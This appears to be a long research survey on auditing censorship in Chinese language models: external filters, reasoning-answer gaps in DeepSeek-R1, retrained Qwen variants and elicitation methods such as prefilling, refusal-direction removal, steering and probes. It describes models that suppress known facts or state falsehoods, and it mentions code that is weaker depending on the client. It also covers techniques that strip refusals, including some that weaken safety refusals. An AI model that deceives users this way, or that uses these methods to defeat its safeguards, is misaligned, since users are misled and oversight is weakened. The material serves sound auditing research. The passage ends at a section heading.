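When a company's own service censors more than a copy of the model hosted elsewhere, an external filter is the obvious explanation. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for such filters directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In March 2025 they tested five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on information controls in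 China, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every question five times on each service.

A program typed the questions into the websites at a human pace and opened a new chat for each one. The researchers also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's servers. This traffic often contained more than the screen displayed.

Blocking occurred at three stages: when the question arrived, when the service searched the web, and when the model wrote its answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao consistently blocked the same questions. Blocking of answers was much less consistent, which makes sense because the answer varies even when the question is identical. When a service blocked at the search or answer stage, its server had sometimes already sent search references or a nearly complete answer that the browser never showed.

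If the server sends most of an answer and then an error message, the model wrote the answer and something outside the model removed it. This is much better evidence of where the censorship happens than a difference in scores between versions. The removed answer may still have been false or slanted, since a filter can react to a forbidden subject even when the model repeats the official line. A blocked question is less informative because the filter may have acted before the model produced anything. To find out what the model would have said, the auditor needs another copy of the model.

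Ablove and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid forbidden subjects is unreliable. The model's answers vary, users find ways around its refusals, and an innocent question can lead to a forbidden answer. A company facing strict legal penalties would therefore want to filter the model as well, so a filter on a website is no evidence that the model's weights are uncensored.

### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

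DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can compare the reasoning with the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* made this comparison for 646 topics. China Digital Times, a group that archives censored material, had recorded the suppression of at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's programming interface, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They added 20 control topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

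Only 12 of the 646 requests (1.9%) got no answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic's name but the final answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with the control topics. The 72 topics mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action, and none were about technology or the environment.

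The measure tracks words taken from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows that the model had identified the topic, not that it had learned a suppressed fact. An answer that mentions Xinjiang and then praises government policy there would not count as evasive, so the 11% figure may well understate the evasion.

To find out what the answers left out, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's text as the answer R1 should have produced. V3 used words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective" where R1 did not. R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. This part of the study is weaker because V3 received R1's reasoning instead of the original question, so it may sometimes have written a review of that reasoning. The words missing from R1's answers include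 "objective", "dimension" and "suggestion", which one would expect in a review. V3 is also a poor standard of uncensored writing, because the same company made it under the same rules.

The censorship that creates the gap between R1's reasoning and its answers could happen in the model or in DeepSeek's interface. R1's weights produce both parts, so post-training may have taught the model to reason about a subject and then avoid it in the answer. The interface could also have replaced the answer after the model wrote it. Running the same 646 prompts on downloaded weights would distinguish between these explanations.

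### Why R1 looked clean on Amazon

The Amazon result seems to contradict the studies that found censorship in DeepSeek's downloaded weights. CAISI ran downloaded copies and found more Communist Party talking points in their answers than in those of American models. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in R1, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* notes that they reported a much higher rate for smaller downloadable versions than it measured through DeepSeek's interface. Those smaller versions are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Downloaded weights come without an external filter, so the censorship in these smaller models must have come from R1's answers or from Qwen itself.

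Part of the disagreement may come from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's use of a median for their judge-based score. If a model censors 40 questions out of 100 and answers the other 60 like other models, its median difference is zero, the same as for a model that censors nothing. The embedding score is an average, so even a minority of refusals would affect it. The Amazon copy's embedding score on the China questions was almost exactly the same as those of Claude and Meta AI, so it can't have refused very often. It could still have refused occasionally or included official claims in otherwise ordinary answers.

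Language probably matters too. The researchers generated their questions with English prompts, but the weights may be more censored in Chinese. In CAISI's test, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated more than twice as many of the party's talking points in Chinese as in English. An English-language comparison with a Western panel could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

The two sets of results are therefore consistent if R1's weights contain some censorship and DeepSeek's own service adds much more. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly rejects both the idea that R1's censorship is a "thin detachable mask" and the idea that it is an unchangeable part of the model. It also mentions that a sensitive sub-question inside a longer request can make R1 stop reasoning step by step, which an auditor who asks only one question at a time would miss. An auditor could test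 this explanation directly by asking the same questions, in English and Chinese, of one release on DeepSeek's website, on Amazon and on the auditor's own computer, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### From one release to the next

Weights also change between releases with nearly the same name. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and R1-0528 about four months later. CAISI tested both, as well as the later V3.1, and then described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's models therefore became more censored between January and May, even without the company's filters, but V3.1 was less censored than R1-0528.

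If both versions of R1 came from the same pretrained model, the change must lie in post-training. DeepSeek may have meant to restrict the model further on political subjects, or the change may have been a side effect of training for something else. An audit result for "DeepSeek-R1" applies only to the release that was tested. The R1 that someone downloaded in February treats these subjects differently from the R1-0528 that someone downloaded in June, and a service that updated its copy in between may not have told its customers.

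### Does censorship spread to models trained on a Chinese model's answers?

Companies often use distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. If the teacher is Chinese, the student might pick up its censorship. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor on an experiment in which this did not happen. The San Francisco company CTGT trained an American model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model said there was no evidence that they existed, while the student said that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

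*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT, describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an American model, picks up censorship when it is trained to imitate DeepSeek. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, to separate reluctance about China from reluctance about sensitive subjects in general. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers. CTGT reports that DeepSeek's answers to the political questions were about seven standard deviations from what CTGT expected, while the retrained model behaved like the original GPT-OSS.

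The experiment tested whether DeepSeek's censorship would spread to GPT-OSS, the student model. GPT-OSS never had that censorship, so the experiment does not support the Semafor headline's claim that censorship "can be undone". CTGT had built the student for financial work such as pricing options and calculating the present value of an investment, so the training answers presumably contained little about Tiananmen or Xinjiang for it to copy.

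That would explain why Arbabi and Kerschbaum got the opposite result with Llama. They chose DeepSeek's service as a teacher because it was evasive about China, and the student became evasive too. A student probably learns censorship from censored answers and not from answers about finance. A company that uses a Chinese model to generate mathematics exercises would then run little risk of passing on its censorship, but the risk would be greater if it generated general conversation. But this generalises from two experiments. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the students did inherit their teacher's biases and failures.

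CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, and it can't explain why the censorship didn't spread. The company also sells distilled models, although Albergotti reports that these don't use Chinese models. The American officials following this debate worry more about Chinese models gradually shaping public opinion than about refusals. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency based its warning about exposure to official Chinese narratives on tests of models from China-linked companies, so the warning doesn't necessarily apply to every product derived from a Chinese model.

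### Qwen models retrained to remove censorship

In October and November 2026, three organisations released versions of Qwen that they had altered specifically to remove its political slant. Each tested its own work:

| Original model | Altered by | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | 87% | 3.5% |
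| Qwen3.8-27B | Nous Research | Answers taking the Chinese government's position, 803 prompts in English | 22% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | Censored or party-aligned answers on sensitive topics | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo | Censored, biased or propagandistic answers to 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

The first two rows concern the same original model, yet it scored 87% on one test and 22% on the other. The tests differ in language, questions and definition of a bad answer, so the "before" figure depends partly on the test. All three organisations publish the altered models, and Hirundo also repairs models for clients. Each therefore benefits from a test that makes the original look bad and its own version look good. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication of Hirundo's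 or Interpretic's results.

Nous Research's work is the easiest to check because the company published its test and training data along with the weights. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), an account of the release on a Korean developers' forum, the company continued Qwen's training on example answers from Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The answers totaled about 26 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the company trained the model on them twice. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code.

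A model that has stopped taking the government's side may still get facts wrong. Nous Research's model, Arete-27B, scored 2.98 out of 5 for facts, compared with 2.32 for the original, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 22% to 0.9% suggests. Interpretic also warns that its model's substantive answers may be wrong. This matters especially for Qwen, whose false claims are a bigger problem than its refusals, because a repair has to replace those claims with true ones.

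At least one repair had a stated aim other than neutrality. Nous Research says in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) that it wanted to "reinforce Western values", so an auditor should also test Arete for a slant in the other direction. Nous Research trained and tested Arete only in English, and Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese, so neither has shown that its repair works in both languages.

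### Hirundo's code-security experiment

Hirundo also claims that removing political censorship fixes a flaw with no obvious connection to politics. As described earlier, its testers found that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable programs for some clients than for others. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) gives the full design. The model had to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a secret. The testers requested 190 programs for each named client and ran ready-made attacks on every program that worked. For a neutral comparison, they named either no client or a local football fan club.

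The gap between the American and Chinese defence contractors (70% against 59%) is suggestive. With about 190 programs for each client, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 40 comparisons. But Hirundo made several comparisons, and it had picked this task because the gap was clear. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help. In a smaller set of 70 programs per prompt, 74% of the programs for the American contractor were open to attack, against 59% for neutral clients.

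Luria says the experiment proves that the weakness is in the weights. The design is sound on that point, because Hirundo ran the downloaded model itself and wrote the system prompt, so Alibaba's hosted service can't have caused the difference. The further claim that Qwen's political training causes the weaker code depends on the retrained version, in which Hirundo's three main gaps were no longer statistically significant. But retraining changes many things about a model at once. To show that removing the politics made the difference, Hirundo would need a second copy retrained just as heavily on unrelated material.

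The repair was also incomplete, because in another comparison the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo interprets this as a shift in the effect from the client's country to the type of organisation. If so, some of the original gap may have had more to do with the client being a defence contractor than with it being American.

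Two earlier studies make such a gap more believable. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the US government was the customer. Luria calls these results "early evidence of backdoors". But according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and connects the behaviour to how developers build these models, including training data subject to Chinese information controls.

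The same study found ordinary censorship in programming work. Qwen3-Coder refused 54% of coding tasks that touched on subjects Beijing treats as off-limits, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, refused 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2%. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 8%, although DeepSeek's latest model often refuses direct questions about politics. An auditor can't assume that a model that refuses a political question will refuse a related programming task, or the other way round.

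### How much survives retraining

The best evidence that political restrictions can survive retraining comes from companies that weren't trying to remove them. Many businesses now use "decision models", small models that control what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of 17 such models built on Qwen. Hirundo used 496 pairs of requests, one about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere, and measured how much more restrictive each model was toward the request about China, on a scale of 0 to 100. Perplexity's model showed a gap of 16.0 points, and one of Cloudflare's showed a gap of 15.8. OpenAI's decision model showed essentially no gap (−0.2).

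A decision model can act as an external filter, so an American company could put an American chatbot behind a Qwen-based filter and unintentionally block questions about China.

Hirundo's figures only partly support Leybovich's claim that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' own data. Two models built on the same small Qwen model had gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points, and the gaps among models built on Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 10.1 to 23.1. What each vendor did with Qwen clearly mattered a great deal. Google's decision model also had a gap of 5.1, so a moderate gap is not a reliable sign that a model was built on a Chinese one. Hirundo's patch reduced the larger gaps by 46% to 82%, but the worst model still had a gap of 9.7 afterwards.

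Deliberate retraining does much better, removing nearly all of the censorship on the questions that its makers test. Its effect beyond those questions is less certain. For instance, compression can bring refusals back, as it did in Perplexity's R1-1776, though *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes work that used compression to remove R1's censorship. Since many people run compressed copies to save memory, test results for the full-size model may not apply to the copies they use.

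A slant that disappears after a little retraining did not necessarily come from post-training. Nous Research taught its model new answers to political questions, and new answers can hide a slant from any stage of training. The general honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3 is better evidence of where a slant came from, because it didn't teach the model new answers to those questions.

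A fair test of a "decensored" model would use questions its makers haven't seen, in languages they didn't train on, and would include everyday tasks such as writing code or screening requests. It would check facts as well as refusals, and run on the compressed copies that people download. Anyone with the weights can also use them to draw out facts that the model still withholds when questioned.

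## Using open weights to find what a model suppresses

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the true one, or because training taught it to say something else. An auditor can rule out ignorance by getting the same model to state the true fact under other conditions, as with comparisons between languages. If the model has learned the fact but denies it whenever a user asks, that is much better evidence of suppression in training than a gap in its knowledge would be, because a developer can more easily leave a gap by accident.

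Downloaded weights give an auditor more ways to do this, such as writing the first words of the model's answer or changing its activations.

### A test built from Qwen3's falsehoods

The most thorough search of this kind is the March 2026 study of Qwen3 by Casademunt and colleagues. Their 960 questions covered 12 topics: COVID, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square in 1989, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score five of Qwen3-32B's answers to each question from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. Of the lowest-scoring questions, they used ten to tune their techniques and 90 to test them.

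The list of true facts came from GPT-4.1 mini's answers and had over 1,500 entries, about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and that a Czechoslovak document inspired it.

The main tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller related model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also handles images. Each model answered every question ten times under each technique. A fact counts as recovered in the table if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

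| Technique | What it changes | 32B: answers contradicting a fact | 32B: facts recovered | 8B: answers contradicting a fact | 8B: facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 37% | 69% | 45% | 27% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | System prompt | 35% | 76% | 36% | 27% |
| 16 truthful answers to other questions | Earlier conversation | 21% | 86% | 48% | 50% |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | Start of the answer | 29% | 77% | 48% | 37% |
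| Model continues the user's next message | Whose turn it writes | 41% | 54% | 15% | 18% |
| Model continues a plain document | Chat format | 17% | 85% | 29% | 61% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | Activations | 25% | 85% | 46% | 40% |
| Refusal direction removed | Weights | 23% | 86% | 58% | 43% |
| Training on general honesty | Weights | 33% | 77% | 37% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | Nothing | 4% | 98% | 4% | 98% |

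Qwen3-32B revealed 69% of the facts when it was simply asked each question ten times, without any of the techniques. An auditor who asks only once could easily mistake suppression for a lack of knowledge. The smaller model is a better test of the techniques because it revealed so few facts without them. It omitted 30% of the facts from all ten answers, but only 7% after the honesty training, so most of the original omissions were not due to a lack of knowledge.

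The plain-document technique drops the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Post-training mostly shapes what a model writes after the assistant's marker, so without the markers the model behaves more like one that has only been pretrained. Random chat exchanges used in place of the 16 sample answers also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful, so the length of the conversation may matter more than the honesty of the answers in it. Using 32 examples worked less well than using 16.

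Removing refusals did not reliably produce true answers. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 18% of answers to under 1%, but false answers replaced them, raising the share of answers that contradicted a fact from 45% to 58%.

No technique eliminated false answers. The best result for Qwen3-32B, 17%, is still about four times GPT-4.1 mini's rate.

### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried the two techniques that need only control over the input text on three much larger Chinese models:

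| Model | Facts recovered, no technique | With 16 sample answers | With a plain document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 67% | 81% |

With the plain document, the share of DeepSeek's answers that contradicted a fact fell from 38% to 6%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's rate. Suppression in these models evidently works well against ordinary questions but poorly against unusual ones. Chinese developers have since released newer models, and the developers could train against both techniques now that the study is public.

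### What the recovered facts prove

The researchers' choice of questions limits what they can conclude. Because refusals scored 50, a question that drew four falsehoods and one correct answer averaged 20 and ranked ahead of a question that Qwen3-32B always refused. The researchers wanted such mixed questions, but as a result the 69% figure describes questions on which suppression was already incomplete. It doesn't measure how much Qwen3 has learned about subjects it always refuses to discuss, or how often it knows the truth when it states a political falsehood in general.

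The list of facts also came from GPT-4.1 mini, an American company's model, so the test measures agreement with that model. A technique that made Qwen3 talk more like a Western assistant would raise its score even if it revealed nothing. This may have happened in the training experiments. On the ten tuning questions, training on Alpaca, a standard collection of chat exchanges, made Qwen3 more truthful, but training on the same Alpaca questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model did not. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have moved the model towards non-Chinese values. But this can't explain the main honesty result, because Qwen3-32B wrote the answers in the training set behind that result, and none of them concerned the censored topics.

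A more serious worry is that the model may have guessed. The plain document prompted it to write what an unbiased system would answer in place of a censored Chinese one. A model could respond with a generic account of arrests and surveillance that matches several facts on the list by chance, though it is much less likely to guess a detail as specific as Charter 77. An auditor could estimate the guessing rate by asking about an invented dissident in the same way and counting the arrests the model makes up.

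The published answers include invented details, such as the wrong names for Liu Xiaobo's wife and, in one answer, a deal in which she promised he would renounce the Nobel Prize. The judge credited that answer with nine correct facts and no contradictions, because the fact check only counts statements that contradict the list. The separate honesty score, 20 out of 100, did reflect the problem. Elicitation can give an auditor good leads, but the auditor still needs to check each recovered fact against an outside source.

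### Can a model detect its own falsehoods?

Casademunt and colleagues also used the same Qwen3 answers to test lie detection, which means classifying answers as true or false without changing how the model writes them. They left out ambiguous answers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers a method labels false and the share of true answers it labels true. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

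| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 92% | 96% |
| The model judges its own answer, presented as another model's | 86% | 83% |
| The model says whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75% | 34% |
| A linear probe reads the model's activations | 71% | 83% |

When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the false ones and only 8% of the true ones. It came within six points of GPT-4.1 mini, which serves as an upper bound because it has no censorship training on these topics. This is a useful screen that takes little effort, since an auditor needs no list of facts to run it.

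It is weaker evidence that the model has the suppressed fact, because the instructions asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. A model could reject a paragraph of official slogans for its tone even if it lacked the fact. Asking the model directly about its last answer worked much worse, at least in the smaller model, which reported errors after 52% of its true answers and only 21% of its false ones.

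A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe labels the answer deceptive. The researchers trained theirs on 306 pairs of examples with no connection to China. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had told the model to be accurate in one and inaccurate in the other. The probe therefore learned how an instruction to deceive changes the activations, and the researchers hoped the same pattern would appear when Qwen3 denied something it had learned.

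The researchers consider the results further evidence that censored models internally represent which of their statements are false, but that conclusion seems premature. On TruthfulQA, a standard set of true and false answers to general questions, the probes ranked a false answer above a true one only 61% of the time for the larger model and 53% for the smaller, where chance is 50%. On answers to the ten tuning questions, the figure was about 55% for both. The probe for Qwen3-32B also flagged 43% of that model's true answers. It may be responding to something that often accompanies censored answers, such as their official tone, rather than falsehood itself.

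*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* warns more generally against treating a probe's accuracy as evidence of censorship. In nine open-weight models, a probe could separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones with perfect accuracy. But in the two models tested this way, it could also separate food from technology, and in Qwen3-8B it could separate randomly labelled prompts. With 48 examples and thousands of activations, some combination of weights will fit almost any labels. A harder test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. Probes scored between 94% and 100% on this test in eight models, so those models represent political sensitivity as a general category. But a model can recognise a sensitive topic without censoring it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was one of the eight, and Yi-1.5, a Chinese model, also recognised these topics but never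 refused to discuss them in English.

### Finding the direction that controls refusal

Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers run a model on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers. They average the activations for each group at one of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation) and subtract one average from the other:

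v = mean(h, refused prompts) − mean(h, answered prompts)

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers scale v to a length of one and replace h with h + αv while the model writes. If v controls refusal, a negative α should produce fewer refusals and a positive α more.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, used a refined version of this method on small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Like R1, these models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but they often left it blank on sensitive subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75% of 1,455 prompts about Chinese politics, compared with 5% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It explicitly refused only 32% of the political prompts, but many of its other answers followed the official line. Cyberey and Evans also found a direction for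 this "thought suppression". Steering against it restored the reasoning, and the model then explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China.

The blank reasoning makes it very likely that post-training caused at least part of DeepSeek's suppression. State newspapers in the pretraining text could teach a model the official view of Tiananmen, but they could hardly teach it to skip a reasoning step that only post-training introduces. Skipping the reasoning doesn't cause most of the refusals, though. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused only three of 100 harmless requests when forced to skip its reasoning.

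The full R1 behaves similarly. *R1dacted* presents 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three other models had not flagged as harmful. R1 answered 97% of them with a formulaic statement favourable to China and gave no reasoning. When researchers made it start reasoning, it gave full answers to 98%. A little training may be enough to install such behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores.

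The evidence on R1's smaller versions conflicts. *R1dacted* found censorship in at most 0.3% of their answers, but Cyberey and Evans measured high rates in some of the same models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* attributes the opposite finding to *R1dacted*. The prompts differed, but a technical setting could matter more. DeepSeek recommends inserting a line break that forces these models to reason. If only one team's software did this, the same weights could look censored in just one of the studies. Auditors should therefore publish the exact input format with their results.

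Steering has since worked on a larger model. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) used a judge model that counted official narratives and changes of subject as refusals. Steering cut these refusals from 92% to 24% of Qwen3-Next-80B's answers to 340 prompts about Chinese politics, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. Reversing the steering raised refusals on world politics from 25% to as much as 72%, with only a modest rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Because steering could both lower and raise refusals, there is good evidence that the direction influences them. In two 4-billion-parameter models, however, steering also weakened the safety training, and one of them went from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 55%.

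García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* did, and reports that removing a political direction eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models. But across those three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell only from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the refusals disappeared, but only about 1% of the answers were accurate. Some answers replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Removing the direction probably also removed information about the event, so a false answer after steering doesn't show that the model never had the fact.

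Steering can also push an answer too far. When Cyberey and Evans asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model repeated the One-China principle. Moderate steering made it acknowledge that the issue was complicated, and stronger steering made it call Taiwan an independent nation. These answers don't reveal a hidden opinion, because the researchers chose how strongly to steer the model. Steering is more informative about names and dates, which an auditor can check.

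The newest work, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), tries to trace the mechanism of refusal in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B and two American models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each, a small component in the middle layers acts as a gate. When it responds to a sensitive or harmful prompt, components in later layers amplify the signal towards refusal. Disabling the gate suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. In Qwen3-8B, the gate accounts for less than 1% of the measured direct effect on the output, so a search for components with large direct effects would miss it. American models use the same kind of mechanism to refuse harmful requests, so finding it in a Chinese model shows how the model refuses but provides no evidence about who wanted it to refuse political questions.

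### Searching for forbidden topics

All of these methods start from a topic someone already suspects. In May 2025, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* introduced a way to search for topics without a list. Its program starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening of the model's answer so that the model continues with a list of forbidden subjects. The program keeps up to ten terms and discards duplicates. The model then writes six requests about each new term and tries to answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the program records the term as forbidden and uses it to start another round. The refusal check matters because a model can easily invent a list of forbidden topics.

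The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3, an American model whose developer had published its safety training data. The data covered 36 kinds of request that the model should decline. The program found 30 of them, according to the paper's breakdown (its abstract gives 31), a small improvement over the 28 found by asking the model for its forbidden topics, and it took a much longer search. The difference mattered more on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, where asking directly turned up the usual safety topics but missed the Chinese political ones. The program found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, the pandemic and censorship itself.

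The program works only if the auditor can write the start of the model's answer. In 2025, Anthropic's service allowed this, but the services for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did not. With open weights, the auditor can always do it. The program's designers acknowledge that it also can't distinguish refusals the developer intended from refusals that spread from other training.

A bigger problem is that the program looks only for refusals. In the tests for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but a judge model gave their answers the highest possible rating for propaganda. The program would find less in each new Qwen model, even if the censorship were getting worse. It would also miss answers that avoid the request without refusing it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that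 four Chinese models did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

An auditor could replace the program's refusal check with the self-judging test, in which the model rates its own answers as if another model had written them. This would catch some falsehoods on topics for which nobody has compiled facts. It would also produce false alarms on thousands of ordinary topics, so people would have to check the flagged answers.

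### Falsehoods learned as fact

Elicitation can recover the truth only if the model has learned it. Suppose a developer trained a model on many documents stating that a competitor's car had failed a safety test, and the model saw almost nothing to contradict them. The model would repeat the claim even if the auditor asked ten times, changed the chat format or removed refusals. If the model then judged its own answer, it would probably rate the claim as accurate. The auditor could not tell the planted claim from an honest mistake. Researchers have trained models to hold false beliefs of this kind to test detection methods.

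García-Ferrero and colleagues accept that steering can bring out only what a model has already learned. They argue that this matters little in practice, because it is extremely hard to remove a subject completely from modern training collections. This is convincing for Tiananmen or Xinjiang, since countless websites describe both in many languages. It is much less so for an obscure company or a minor official, about whom the whole collection might contain a few dozen pages. A developer could outweigh those with a modest number of new documents.

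If elicitation finds nothing, the model may not have learned the fact, it may have learned a falsehood instead, or the technique may have been too weak. Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to be a neutral encyclopedia recovered no more facts than asking it normally, but training it on honesty recovered almost three times as many, so an auditor who had tried only the instruction would have concluded that the model knew very little.

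## Comparing the internal workings of two models

The program that searches for forbidden topics needs no list of topics, but it looks only for refusals. Comparing the activations of two models could in principle show an auditor a difference that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers call this approach model diffing. It is similar to how programmers check a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed.

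An auditor can compare the activations of two versions of one model number by number. That fails for models from different companies, because the 500th number in Llama's activations has nothing to do with the 500th number in Qwen's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapted a method that researchers had mostly used on retrained copies of a single model, and applied it to models with different designs. The differences included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

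### From one model's features to two

At each layer, Qwen3-8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers. It has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts, so each number plays a part in many of them and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the numbers as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength at this point in the text. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to the original activations. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages where it is strongest, or have a language model read them and write a label.

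A crosscoder makes one list of features for two models that are reading the same text. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one in each model's activations. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature, which researchers express as the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If a feature's direction has length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, R is 0.75. A value of 1 means only A uses the feature, 0 means only B does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

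### Reserving features for each model

An ordinary crosscoder is bad at finding the features an auditor wants, which are those that only one model uses. It can use only a limited number of features, and training keeps those that reduce the total error most. This favors features that both models use, because they reduce the error for both.

Suppose there is room for one more feature. A feature for football would reduce the error by 3 in Llama and by 3 in Qwen. A feature for the party line would reduce it by 5 in Qwen and by 0 in Llama. Training adds the football feature because it reduces the total error by 6 rather than 5, even though the party-line feature would reduce Qwen's error more.

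Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the list in advance into features reserved for A, features reserved for B and shared features. Training minimises this loss, added up over all the tokens:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + αL_aux

Each model's reconstruction, x̂ᴬ or x̂ᴮ, may use only the shared features and those reserved for that model. The last term, with α set to 0.03, revives features that have stopped responding to any text. In the example, a feature in a slot reserved for Qwen can no longer help reconstruct Llama's activations. Football is now worth 3 there and the party line 5, so the slot goes to the party line, though football can still be a shared feature.

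However, training will fill the reserved slots even if the models differ in fewer ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on artificial activations for two imaginary models, generated from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The dedicated version recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the list of features was shorter than the list of concepts, as it probably is for real models. It usually also produced more false alarms, such as shared concepts that it assigned to one model. They argue that this trade-off suits a safety audit, since an auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature that never appeared. That is reasonable as long as there are few enough false alarms to check.

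### Party alignment, American exceptionalism and copyright

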